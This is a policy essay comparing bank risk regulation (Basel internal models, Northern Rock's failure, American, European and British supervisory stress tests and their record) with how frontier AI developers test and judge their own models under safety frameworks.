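# Bank stress tests, output floors and senior-manager accountability as models for evaluating frontier AI

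## Banks and AI developers that measure their own risk

Banking regulation limits how much a bank may lend for each pound of its shareholders' money. The limit depends on how risky the lending is, and in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–09 regulators increasingly let large banks estimate much of that risk themselves. After the crisis, regulators tightened their oversight in three ways. In a supervisory stress test, which American regulators first ran on their largest banks in 2009, the regulator devises a hypothetical recession and estimates, or checks, how much capital each bank would have left after it. An output floor limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models, because the risk total it uses may not fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard rulebook. A senior-manager regime, such as Britain's, gives named executives written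 responsibilities and lets a regulator sanction them personally.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in a position similar to that of banks before the reforms. They decide which dangers to test their models for, run most of the tests and judge the results. The banking reforms are a natural place to look for remedies, especially because they have been in use long enough to have a record, which includes retreats from some of them. Whether they would work for AI depends on how they work in banking, starting with capital.

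### Capital and risk weights

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders. It absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. To work out how much capital it needs, a bank multiplies each exposure by a weight that reflects the exposure's riskiness and adds up the results. The bank must hold capital equal to a set percentage of this total, which is called its risk-weighted assets (RWA).

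A mortgage of 100 with a risk weight of 50 per cent counts as 50 of RWA. If the requirement is 8 per cent, the bank needs 4 of capital and can borrow the other 96. At a weight of 15 per cent, the loan counts as only 15 and the bank needs 1.2 of capital, even though the borrower and the house are the same. If the loan then loses 2 of its value, the shareholders of a bank with 4 of capital absorb the loss and have 2 left, while a bank with 1.2 loses all its capital and cannot repay its creditors in full.

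Shareholders may still prefer the second bank. If the loan earns a profit of 0.5 a year, the return is 12.5 per cent on capital of 4 and about 42 per cent on capital of 1.2. A low weight also makes a bank look better capitalised, because the capital ratio is capital divided by RWA. A bank can raise that ratio without adding capital if it calculates a smaller RWA figure.

So it matters a good deal who sets the weights. The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of national supervisors whose agreements have no legal force until countries adopt them. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad categories and gave residential mortgages a weight of 50 per cent. The Committee published Basel II in 2004, and most member countries put it into effect in 2007. Under Basel II, a bank could use the standardised approach, in which the rulebook sets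 the same weights for every bank, or it could calculate its weights with its own statistical models, known as internal models, once its supervisor had approved them.

For a mortgage, such a bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default, how much the borrower would then owe, and what share of that debt the bank would fail to recover. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a risk weight. The weight is proportional to the share lost, so a bank that lowers that estimate from 20 to 10 per cent halves the capital it needs for the loan. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) explains that banks lending to companies could estimate only the chance of default, while supervisors supplied the other figures. For mortgages and other retail loans, the bank had to produce all the estimates itself.

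Supervisors had reasons to let banks use their own risk models. Under the 1988 accord, a cautious mortgage and a much less cautious one could carry the same risk weight, so banks had no regulatory reason to prefer the cautious one. Arnal and Lannoo give two arguments that persuaded supervisors: a safe loan book deserves a lower capital requirement than a risky one, and a bank that has to build models good enough for approval has a reason to keep proper data and controls. Both arguments are sound, but neither addresses the bank's interest in the risk estimates its models produce.

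### Supervision by principle

Britain also relied on its banks in a broader sense. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had taken over bank supervision from the Bank of England, practised what it called principles-based regulation. It described the results it wanted, such as adequate financial resources and sound risk controls, and left firms to decide how to achieve them. Its supervisors then assessed whether a firm's management and controls seemed up to the task. The FSA kept this approach even after failing badly. In March 2008, when it published a critical internal review of its work, it confirmed its support for "outcomes-focused, more principles-based regulation" and repeated that boards and managements carry the primary responsibility for their firms.

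There is also a reasonable case for this approach. A supervisor with a few staff per bank will never know the business as well as the people who run it, and detailed rules encourage firms to comply with the letter and no more. But the approach works only if the supervisor closely examines what the firm reports. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the FSA held eight supervisory meetings with Northern Rock, the bank whose failure prompted the review, between January 2005 and August 2007, or about one every four months.

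### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in the north-east of England. Until 1997 it was a building society, a savings and mortgage bank owned by its members. It then floated on the stock market. According to *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009), its total assets grew from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, or 23.2 per cent a year. Retail deposits grew more slowly, and their share of the bank's liabilities fell from 60 per cent to 23 per cent over the same period. The bank filled the gap by borrowing in the capital markets and selling securities backed by its mortgages.

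Capital did not keep up either. By June 2007 the bank's assets were 58 times its common equity, the part of its capital that belongs to voting shareholders, so a fall of about 1.7 per cent in the value of its assets would have wiped out that equity. The bank still met its capital requirement because the requirement applied to risk-weighted assets (RWA), and mortgages carried a low weight.

At the end of June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own models under Basel II. The models gave lower risk weights to the same mortgages, which made up nearly all of the bank's business, so on paper it now had capital to spare. With its half-year results, the bank announced a 30 per cent dividend rise and a plan to buy back shares, The Irish Times reported in *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*. Dividends and buy-backs both take capital out of a bank.

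On 9 August the markets for short-term funding all but froze, after the French bank BNP Paribas closed three funds that had invested in American subprime mortgages. Northern Rock had almost no subprime loans, but it borrowed from the same lenders. On 13 August its managers told the FSA that they were in difficulty. The authorities spent a month looking for a solution, including a possible buyer, and found none. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008), the BBC reported at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. By the next day, eleven weeks after the approval of the models, customers were queuing outside the branches in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times.

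Northern Rock's customers withdrew around £3 billion in three days, about 11 per cent of its retail deposits. The run stopped only when the government guaranteed the remaining deposits. The National Audit Office (2009) reports that the guarantees came to cover up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities. In February 2008 the government took the bank into public ownership. The Treasury Committee called the directors the "principal authors" of the bank's difficulties and described their business model as reckless. It found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to ensure that the bank would not endanger the wider system.

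Northern Rock failed because professional lenders declined to renew its short-term borrowing, not because its models had misjudged its borrowers, so its story, often told as a warning against internal models, needs some care. Its loans still looked sound when the run began, and Shin shows that the lenders' fatal withdrawal had already happened out of sight. Over 2007 as a whole, the bank lost a net £11.7 billion of this funding, several times its common equity, and no plausible capital requirement would have replaced that much cash. Capital mattered less directly. Shin argues that because shareholders had so little money at stake, even a small rise in lenders' caution was enough to make them pull back.

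Banks can also exploit risk weights that regulators set. In a chapter of Bruni and Llewellyn's *The Failure of Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Marco Onado traces banks' thin capital to the years before Basel II, when regulators still set the weights under the 1988 accord. Northern Rock had invested heavily in an asset with a low weight, and its total assets grew far beyond its risk-weighted assets (RWA). Other banks did the same on a larger scale. Onado cites International Monetary Fund figures for the ten largest listed banks in Europe and the United States, whose combined assets doubled in five years to 15 trillion euros while their RWA reached only about 5 trillion.

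After the approval of June 2007, the bank's measured risk fell while its actual risk stayed the same, and it prepared to release capital as a result. The bank also chose which disasters to test for, and its failure there is more instructive. Its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, told MPs that it had planned for a 40 per cent fall in house prices, which is a severe test. According to the BBC's report, *Rock risks 'were not foreseeable'*, he added that it had not tested for a sudden freeze in global markets, which it had "deemed implausible".

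### How AI developers test their own models

A frontier developer's equivalent of a capital plan is its safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when they appear. Anthropic published the first prominent one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The three share a basic design. The developer picks a few areas of severe danger, typically biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area it describes a threshold, for example that a model could give a person with ordinary scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. These include training the model to refuse certain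 requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it and protecting its weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a copy) from theft.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For the biological example, it might ask the model expert questions, give it laboratory planning tasks, or compare how far novices get with and without its help. The results depend a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability with better prompts, software tools or further training. An outsider who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did not try very hard.

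The developer then decides what the results mean. This requires judgement, because thresholds are usually written in words rather than numbers and the evidence is often mixed. Outside testers, including government institutes, examine some models before release, but usually on terms agreed with the developer. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them set the thresholds.

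An AI developer chooses the threshold as well as the test, which gives it much more discretion than Basel II gave banks. Regulators set the percentage, the formula and the approval process, and a bank with approved models supplied only the estimates. An AI developer can also revise its framework if the threshold proves inconvenient. It has reasons to want a low reading, since a high one may delay a release or require costly safeguards while competitors carry on.

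### The alleged fault and the three questions

Critics object that banks and AI developers both measure the risk that determines how tightly they are constrained. The objection doesn't depend on fraud. Estimating risk involves many choices that a competent person could defend either way, and an organisation that benefits from low estimates can repeatedly choose in its own favour while believing it is being honest.

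Banks and AI models pose very different dangers. A bank's failure can ruin people and drag down an economy, but the loss is financial. A supervisor can compare it with the capital held to absorb it, and a government with enough money can cover it afterwards, as the British government did for Northern Rock's depositors. The harm from an AI model may be physical, irreversible and impossible to value in money. Neither capital nor a government guarantee can recall a spreading pathogen or undo the deaths it causes. Any part of the banking reforms that relies on measuring losses against capital will therefore need a substitute for that calculation before it can apply to AI, and there may not be one.

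The reforms also contain much that is not arithmetic, and each has to be considered separately. The first question is what fault the stress test, the output floor and the senior-manager regime each repaired, since the faults differed. If a bank never considers a market freeze, a regulator can write one into the stress-test scenario, but a floor under the bank's mortgage risk weights would not correct the omission. The second question is what each reform needed in order to work, including data, legal powers, skilled staff and the willingness to use them. The FSA had the legal power to refuse Northern Rock's models but approved them. The last question is whether those things exist for frontier AI or could be created.

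## How a supervisor-run stress test works

In a supervisory stress test, the regulator chooses which disaster to test for and uses the same one for every large bank, whereas Northern Rock's managers chose their own. Somebody also has to supply figures on each bank's loans, calculate how those loans would perform in the imagined recession, and decide whether the bank would have enough capital afterwards. American regulators shared this work with the banks in 2009, then took over more of it in the annual tests that followed. European authorities still leave much of it to the banks.

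### The American test of 2009

At the end of 2008, the 19 largest American banking groups all held more capital than the rules required, many of them far more. Investors were still worried, because mortgage losses were mounting and outsiders could not tell which banks would bear them. The banks' own stress tests were little help. Regulators and bank officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that those tests had not covered the banks' whole portfolios.

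In February 2009 the Treasury announced the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, ran it with two other bank regulators. They tested all 19 American banking groups with assets above $100 billion, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They published the results on 7 May, less than three months after the announcement.

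The regulators began with two scenarios, set out in the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The baseline was an average of three published forecasts. In the "more adverse" scenario, the economy shrank by 3.3 per cent in 2009 and grew by 0.5 per cent in 2010, when unemployment averaged 10.3 per cent. House prices fell by 22 per cent and then by another 7 per cent. The regulators used past forecasting errors to decide how severe to make this scenario, and estimated the chance of such high unemployment at roughly 10 per cent. They did not intend it as a worst case, and some critics thought it too mild. It looked milder still by late April, when forecasters had raised their average prediction for unemployment in 2010 from 8.8 to 9.3 per cent.

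The banks made the first estimates. Each projected its losses over the two years on 12 categories of loans and on its securities, along with the revenue available to cover them. The five firms with the largest trading operations also estimated what they would lose if the market falls of late 2008 happened again. As a guide, the regulators gave every bank ranges of loss rates, such as 3 to 4 per cent on prime mortgages, 21 to 28 per cent on subprime mortgages and 18 to 20 per cent on credit cards. A bank could use a lower rate if it had evidence that its loans were safer.

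More than 150 supervisors, examiners, analysts and economists then worked through the submissions. They asked for more data, made their own estimates using the same methods for every bank, and compared the banks. No bank could have made that comparison alone, because each had detailed records only of its own loans. The regulators also generally refused to let banks assume they would cut costs as revenue fell, although some bank officials said they would probably do so in such a recession, partly by laying off staff.

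The GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010) describes a dispute over how to value securities whose market price had fallen further than the likely defaults seemed to justify. Some of the regulators' staff wanted to count only the losses from expected defaults, as a new accounting rule allowed. The regulators accepted this for the baseline scenario, but in the more adverse scenario they marked impaired securities down to their market price, since a bank short of cash might have to sell them.

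The regulators estimated total losses of $599 billion in that scenario, according to the results, which the Fed published under the same main title, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009). The projected loss rate on loans was 9.1 per cent over two years, higher than American banks had suffered in the 1930s. The regulators counted $363 billion of revenue, after additions to reserves, against these losses. A bank passed if it would still have common equity of at least 4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (RWA) at the end of 2010, and at least 6 per cent on a broader measure that also counts preferred shares.

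Ten of the 19 banks fell short, by $185 billion in total, almost entirely because they had too little common equity. Since the end of 2008, some had sold assets or exchanged one kind of capital for another, and many had earned more than the regulators had projected. These changes covered $110 billion of the gap and left about $75 billion to raise. Citigroup's shortfall dropped from $92.6 billion to $5.5 billion, partly because it had offered to exchange preferred shares for common ones. Such an exchange gives a bank more of the capital that absorbs losses first but brings in no new money.

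Regulators normally keep the findings of bank examinations secret. This time they published each bank's projected losses by type of loan, its revenue and its shortfall, because they thought investors' uncertainty was itself damaging the banks. Bank of America needed another $33.9 billion of capital and Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, while JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs needed none. Banks with a shortfall had a month to write a plan and until early November to raise the capital, and the Treasury was ready to supply what private investors would not.

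Several bank officials complained to the GAO that the Fed had not fully explained how it estimated losses, although it expected them to document all of their own assumptions.

### The annual test: scenario and data

After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required regular stress tests, the Fed began to project the results with its own models. It now tests banking groups with at least $100 billion of assets, the largest every year and most of the smaller ones every second year. That is why 32 took part in 2026 and 22 in 2025.

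The process starts with the scenario. Under the regulations, which the eCFR (the government's continually updated online edition of federal rules) reproduces, the Fed must use at least a baseline and a "severely adverse" scenario, and must notify the banks of them by 15 February. The severely adverse one determines how much capital they need. The Federal Reserve (2026) gives these figures for the two most recent versions:

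| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Up 5.9 points to 10% | Up 5.5 points to 10% |
| Economic output, peak to trough | Down 7.8% | Down 4.6% |
| House prices | Down 33% | Down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Down 30% | Down 39% |
| Share prices | Down 50% | Down 58% |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Down 3.3 points to 1.0% | Down 1.8 points to 2.3% |

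Unemployment peaks at 10 per cent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, so the rise is larger when the starting rate is lower. The Fed wants the test to be harsher in good times, when banks are more likely to lend carelessly and can raise capital most easily. It also has discretion over how it combines the other shocks. Output falls much less in the 2026 scenario than in the 2025 one, while commercial property and share prices fall further, and the Fed described the two scenarios as similar in severity.

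For banks that trade on a large scale, the Fed also applies a sudden fall in markets to their trading positions and assumes that each bank's largest trading partner defaults. In 2026, ten banks faced one or both of these shocks. The Fed used the positions they held on a single day, 17 October 2025, and acknowledged that another date could have given different losses.

The scenario contains no information about individual banks, so the Fed next needs data from them. Large banks file reports with the Fed every month, quarter and year. The monthly reports cover individual mortgages and credit-card accounts, and the quarterly ones cover individual corporate loans above a certain size. These reports let the Fed distinguish, for example, a mortgage for half the value of a house from one for nearly all of it. If house prices fell by 30 per cent, the lender would probably recover all of the smaller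 loan but only part of the larger one.

### The Fed's models and the lowest ratio

The Federal Reserve combines the banks' data with its scenario in models that it has developed or selected (Federal Reserve, 2026). For many loans, the calculation uses the same three estimates as a bank's internal model under Basel II, but the Fed makes the estimates itself, assuming the recession in its scenario.

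Suppose a company has a credit line of $100 million and has drawn $60 million. Companies in trouble tend to draw more, so the model might project that it would owe $80 million at default. If the chance of default in the scenario is 10 per cent and the bank would lose half of what the company owes, the projected loss is $4 million. The Fed repeats this kind of calculation across millions of loans. If a bank holds too little of some type of loan to model separately, the Fed generally applies a typical loss rate from other banks, which helps to explain why ten banks in the 2026 results have the same credit card loss rate, 17.4 per cent.

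A bank still earns money in a recession, so the Fed also projects revenue. It adds interest income to fees and trading income, then subtracts running costs, including the cost of events such as fraud and lawsuits. The remainder absorbs losses first, and any further losses reduce the bank's capital.

The Fed runs the projection over nine quarters. It assumes the bank's assets stay roughly the same size, so a bank cannot appear to survive by ceasing to lend. It also assumes the bank pays no dividends on its common shares, because the buffer formula accounts for dividends separately. For each quarter, it divides the remaining capital by RWA. It calculates RWA under the standardised approach, so the bank's internal models don't affect the risk weights.

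Supervisors judge a bank on its lowest capital ratio in the nine quarters, which can be well below its final one. In the 2026 test, American Express's ratio started at 10.5 per cent, fell to 9.7 per cent and finished at 12.8 per cent. Judged only on its final ratio, the bank would seem to have gained from the recession. In 2009 the regulators looked at banks' capital positions at the end of the two years, so they could have missed such a dip.

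### From the lowest ratio to a capital requirement

Since 2020 the Fed has turned each bank's result into a requirement known as the stress capital buffer. The bank must hold this buffer on top of the minimum capital ratio of 4.5 per cent. The formula takes the larger of two figures:

- 2.5 per cent of RWA
- the starting capital ratio, minus the lowest projected ratio, plus four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of RWA

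A hypothetical bank has RWA of $500 billion. Its capital ratio starts at 12.0 per cent and falls 3.4 percentage points to a low of 8.6 per cent. It plans to pay $3 billion in dividends over four quarters, which is 0.6 per cent of RWA. The fall and the dividends add up to 4.0 per cent. That is more than 2.5 per cent, the smallest buffer allowed, so the bank's buffer is 4.0 per cent, or $20 billion. With the 4.5 per cent minimum added, the bank needs a ratio of 8.5 per cent. (The very largest banks must add a surcharge.) A bank that entered the recession with exactly 8.5 per cent, lost 3.4 points and paid out 0.6 would still have the minimum.

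The formula required less capital for payments to shareholders than the arrangement it replaced. The Federal Reserve explains that it had previously assumed a bank would continue all its planned dividends and share buy-backs throughout the recession, so the bank had to hold enough capital to pay for nine quarters of them. For the invented bank, nine quarters of dividends at the same rate would be 1.35 per cent of RWA, before any buy-backs.

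Because the buffer depends on how far the ratio falls, a bank with plenty of capital can receive a large one. In the 2026 test, the ratio of Deutsche Bank's American arm fell from 22.6 to 14.4 per cent, which was still higher than most banks started with. That fall of 8.2 points would produce a buffer of at least 8.2 per cent. The ratio of PNC, a large regional bank, fell only from 10.6 to 10.3 per cent. Its buffer would be the 2.5 per cent minimum that applies to every bank, unless it planned unusually large dividends.

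### The results in 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) shows that all 32 banks stayed above the 4.5 per cent minimum capital ratio. Their combined ratio fell from 12.8 per cent to 11.2 per cent in the fourth quarter of the scenario, then recovered to 12.7 per cent. First Citizens had the lowest individual ratio, at 6.7 per cent. Projected losses totalled $708 billion, including $203 billion on credit cards, $158 billion on loans to businesses and $77 billion on commercial property.

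Those losses are larger than the $599 billion of 2009, yet they did far less damage, partly because the banks now have more capital and more loans. Revenue also matters. In 2009 the regulators expected revenue to cover about three-fifths of losses. In 2026 the Fed projected $719 billion of revenue, slightly more than the banks would lose or have to set aside for bad loans. The ratio still fell in the first year because the losses came sooner than the revenue.

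Readers can infer little about projected losses from the scenario alone, as mortgages show. House prices fell by about 27 per cent over the two years of the 2009 scenario and by 30 per cent in the 2026 scenario, but the projected loss on ordinary first mortgages was 8.8 per cent in 2009 and only 1.5 per cent in 2026. In 2009 the banks held many loans that they had made on lax terms in 2006 and 2007, and house prices had already dropped sharply before the scenario began. The models had also changed by 2026, and the published totals do not show how much of the gap is due to the loans and how much to the models.

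Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the fall of 1.6 percentage points was the smallest since the Fed redesigned the system in 2020. The fall in 2025 was 1.8 points, though for fewer banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Accessibility Tables* (2026), heavier loan losses and smaller gains on bonds each made the 2026 fall 0.2 points larger, while higher projected interest income made it 0.5 points smaller. Some of the increase in income came from the scenario, in which interest rates fell less than the year before, and some came from the Fed's models, which project more interest income during a recession for banks that have recently earned more. That may be reasonable, but it means that a good year for banks can make the next test easier, even though the Fed designs its scenarios to do the opposite.

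The results did not change how much capital the banks had to hold. In February, more than four months before publishing them, the Federal Reserve (2026) had voted to keep every bank's capital buffer unchanged until 2027. It was consulting the public on its models, and Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said that waiting would allow it to "correct any deficiencies" that the consultation exposed. In September, the Fed adopted wider changes to the test (Campbell, 2026).

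Not setting requirements with models that may soon change is defensible, but the decision also removed the main consequence of the 2026 test. First Citizens, whose ratio fell by 4.5 points, and PNC, whose ratio fell by 0.3 points, both kept their existing buffers.

### Tests that use the banks' own models

In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates a stress test, usually every two years. The 2025 round covered 64 banks. The European Systemic Risk Board, a body of central banks and regulators, writes the scenario, and the banks project their own results over three years, largely with their own models. The EBA's methodology requires them to hold their balance sheets constant in these projections and limits some of the income they may count. Supervisors compare the submissions with their own estimates and can send them back for correction. The test has no pass mark,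 but supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital to expect from each bank above its legal requirements.

The Bank of England also writes a scenario and has the banks run it through their own models, but it has more control over the results. Its staff check the submissions against the Bank's models and against one another, adjust any that seem too optimistic, and publish the results as the Bank's own figures. The Bank compares each bank's lowest capital ratio in the scenario with a threshold called the hurdle rate, and can require a bank that falls below it to strengthen its capital. Seven large lenders took part in 2025. In 2024, the Bank ran a test without submissions from the banks, using only its own models and data it already had.

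Letting banks do the modelling has advantages. A bank knows things about its customers that no standard report captures, and managers who must work through a severe recession in detail may find weaknesses they would otherwise have missed. The supervisor also learns how well the bank understands its own business. The drawback, as with internal models, is that a bank gains from a low estimate of its losses. Supervisors can challenge the choices that produced the estimate, but they must first find them in dozens of models that the banks' staff know better.

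The Fed avoids most of this by applying one set of models to every bank, but an unusual bank may then suffer from assumptions that suit the others. In 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley asked the Fed to reconsider its buffer, and the Fed agreed to recalculate it. The Fed then made two changes to its models for the 2026 test that were consistent with that decision. The test assumes that a bank's largest trading partner defaults. The Fed had exempted only seven governments from this assumption, and one of the changes exempted every government with a credit rating of AA- or higher. A mistake in a common model can also affect every bank's result at once, whereas 30 separate models are likely to have some different mistakes.

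The EBA has moved some way towards the American approach. It introduced a central model for banks' fee income in 2023 and centralised the projection of their interest income in 2025, while the banks continued to estimate their own loan losses.

### Four jobs in one test

People describe all these exercises as regulator-run, which hides a good deal. A stress test involves four jobs, and the authorities have divided them as follows:

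| Test | Writing the scenario | Supplying the data | Running the model | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAP, 2009 | US regulators | Banks | Banks first, then US regulators | US regulators |
| Annual US test | The Fed | Banks | The Fed | The Fed, mainly by formula |
| EU test | European Systemic Risk Board | Banks | Mostly banks, with checks by supervisors | Each bank's supervisor |
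| British test | Bank of England | Banks | Banks, with adjustments by the Bank of England | Bank of England |

A regulator that writes the scenario can make banks consider a disaster they would rather ignore. Writing one also takes fairly little work. In 2009 regulators had a scenario ready within weeks, with the help of published forecasts. But a bank can still report a comfortable result under an official scenario if it runs the model itself and nobody checks the work closely.

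Taking over the model deals with that problem but requires much more of the Fed. It needs specialists in everything from credit cards to derivatives, and years of records on how loans performed in earlier recessions. Without those records, it could write a severe scenario but would have little basis for estimating a bank's losses in it.

The authority that judges the result needs a standard and the will to apply it. A formula helps because officials do not have to decide each year whether to confront a particular bank. But it cannot bind the people who control it, as the Fed showed when it decided to hold buffers steady in 2026.

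Banks supply the data in every version, including the American one. If a bank records a borrower's income wrongly, the Fed's model will turn the error into a loss estimate that looks as precise as any other. To guard against this, regulators require banks to file reports in a standard form and penalise false ones. Supervisors can compare the figures with audited accounts, and examiners can go into a bank and read the loan files. The Fed can run its own models on the banks' data because it has the legal power to demand the data and the staff to check it.

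## What bank stress tests caught and what they missed

Stress tests are hard to check directly because the recession in the scenario almost never happens. A bank's survival through a few ordinary years after passing says very little about whether the test was accurate. Researchers have had to use other evidence, such as how share prices moved when regulators published the results and whether tested banks then lent differently. The clearest evidence comes from banks that collapsed soon after passing, and from a large American bank that collapsed before its first test.

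### What investors learned from the results

*The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (Peristiani, Morgan and Savino, 2010) examines whether the results of the 2009 American test were news to investors. For each of the 18 listed banks in the test, it estimates how the share price had moved with an index of financial companies before the crisis. Any movement in the three days around an announcement that this relationship didn't explain was an "abnormal return" and a sign that investors had learned something.

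The largest movement in share prices came over three days in late February, when the Treasury explained the terms on which it would supply capital and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Nine of the 18 banks later turned out to need capital. Their shares gained about 25 per cent more over those days than expected from the index's movement, compared with 2 per cent for the other nine. Investors had evidently worked out which banks were weak ten weeks before the regulators named them.

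Investors had not worked out how weak the weaker banks were. When the results appeared in May, shares in these nine banks rose by another 13 per cent, probably because the total shortfall of $75 billion was smaller than the $100 billion to $200 billion that analysts had forecast. Peristiani and colleagues used each bank's February gain as a measure of the shortfall investors expected. After allowing for this, they found that banks with larger shortfalls did worse. Without the allowance, the size of the shortfall explained almost none of the difference between banks.

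Government support helped calm investors, along with the information from the tests. In February the cost of insuring the weaker banks' debt fell sharply compared with that of the stronger ones, which suggests that lenders were relieved that there would be no nationalisation. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury in 2009 and later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the government's offer of capital played a big role in the test's success. Nine of the ten banks with a shortfall then raised private money by the deadline. Nobody can say how many would have done so if regulators had published the same numbers without the government's offer.

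Later tests took place in calmer times, and studies of average share-price movements gave mixed results. But an average can hide news. If one bank's shares rise by 3 per cent and another's fall by 3 per cent, the average is zero, even though investors have learned something about both. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) therefore measured the size of each abnormal movement and ignored its direction. On nine dates between 2009 and 2015 when the Fed published results, the movement averaged 2.75 per cent. It was larger than normal on all nine, and by a statistically significant margin on seven.

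Shares in large banks outside the test moved by 2.38 per cent on average, which suggests that much of the news concerned banking in general. The price of insurance against a tested bank's default moved unusually only in 2009. Flannery and colleagues also warn that few banks failed the later tests and that the period was fairly calm for the industry.

Luca Guerrieri and Michele Modugno, economists at the Federal Reserve, compared how different kinds of assets reacted to the results. They concluded that investors took the results as a sign of the banks' resilience, not only as a clue to how much each bank could pay its shareholders. These studies show that regulators told markets something new, but they don't show that the regulators were right, because a mistaken verdict can also move share prices.

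### How tested banks changed their lending

Regulators also act on what they find. In 2018 the Fed's test revealed that one bank had concentrated its exposure in a few trading partners. The bank promptly reduced the risk after supervisors raised the matter (Barr, 2023, *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*). Most of the tests' effect on banks is less visible, because a bank that knows the Fed will project its losses can change its lending beforehand.

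*Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks reduced their lending, particularly to relatively risky borrowers. A bank might avoid such borrowers to keep its projected losses down, but the tests could also have had the opposite effect, because risky borrowers pay more interest, which helps to cover the cost of holding extra capital.

*Stress Tests and Small Business Lending* (Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, 2018) compared 32 tested banking groups with one another, because large tested banks differ from small untested ones in too many ways for a simple comparison. It measured each bank's exposure to the test by how far its capital ratio fell under the Fed's severe scenario, using results from 2012 to 2016. Banks with exposure one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) charged small businesses about 0.4 percentage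 points more interest. The increase was about 0.7 points on riskier loans near the bank's own branches and roughly zero on safe loans.

Banks tended to withdraw from places where they had no branch and knew less about their borrowers. The more exposed banks cut small-business lending most in counties where employment swings sharply with the national economy. Total lending to small businesses did not fall, because smaller banks outside the test took over the customers.

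Other studies have found less effect on lending. Cortés and colleagues report that *The Impact of Post Stress Tests Capital on Bank Lending* (Bassett and Berrospide, 2018) found no harm to loan growth in general. Flannery and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of loans that tested banks held. These results can all be true. Flannery and colleagues had totals only for broad categories of loan, so they could not have seen a bank replace loans to risky small firms with loans to safe ones in the same category.

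Higher capital requirements alone might even have encouraged banks to take more risk. According to HEC Lausanne, a Swiss business school, tested banks in a study by Diane Pierret and Roberto Steri faced requirements averaging 6.8 per cent of assets, against 3 per cent for other banks. Pierret and Steri argue that higher requirements can't replace the scrutiny of a stress test, which discourages banks from making riskier loans to cover the cost of this capital.

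On balance, the tests probably made the largest banks more careful. Some of the risk those banks gave up went to lenders the Fed did not test. That is reasonable if those lenders are small enough to fail without much damage, but it makes the size threshold for testing an important choice.

### What March 2020 shows

The pandemic was close to a real test. American unemployment reached nearly 15 per cent in April 2020, well above the 10 per cent in the Fed's usual scenario, and no large bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2024) puts the combined capital ratio of the large banks at 12.7 per cent at the end of that year, compared with about 5 per cent before the crisis of 2007–09.

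The banks entered the pandemic with far more capital than they had in 2007, and the stress tests were one reason. But the pandemic provides little evidence of whether the Fed's loss estimates were accurate. Congress sent money to households, raised unemployment benefits and gave businesses loans they did not have to repay. Many lenders let borrowers postpone payments. The Fed bought bonds on an enormous scale to keep markets open, and from mid-2020 it restricted the large banks' dividends and share buy-backs, which kept capital inside them. Millions of people who would have defaulted in an ordinary recession of that depth were able to pay.

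The Fed did not treat its existing scenario as sufficient either, and ran a second round of tests in the autumn of 2020. Its models rely on historical data, and Barr says such models may be unreliable for events such as a once-in-a-lifetime pandemic.

### The Irish banks and Dexia

European supervisors' early tests went much worse. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors, the EBA's predecessor, published results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks tested, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later the Irish government, which had guaranteed its banks' debts and could no longer afford their losses, asked the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue. In December the government took majority control of Allied Irish Banks.

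The scenario included a further recession, but the test projected losses far too small for banks that had lent so heavily against Irish property. The Central Bank of Ireland then hired the asset manager BlackRock to examine the loans. In March 2011 the central bank told four lenders to raise €24 billion, nearly seven times the shortfall the European test had found across the continent. Much of the difference came from outsiders taking a more sceptical view of what borrowers would repay, and part came from a stricter capital target.

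Supervisors were also lenient in testing government debt, the risk that most worried investors in 2010. The scenario included a fall in government bond prices, but supervisors applied it only to bonds that banks held for trading. Banks held most of their government bonds outside the trading book, where supervisors assumed that no government would default. Less than two years later, Greece imposed heavy losses on its private lenders.

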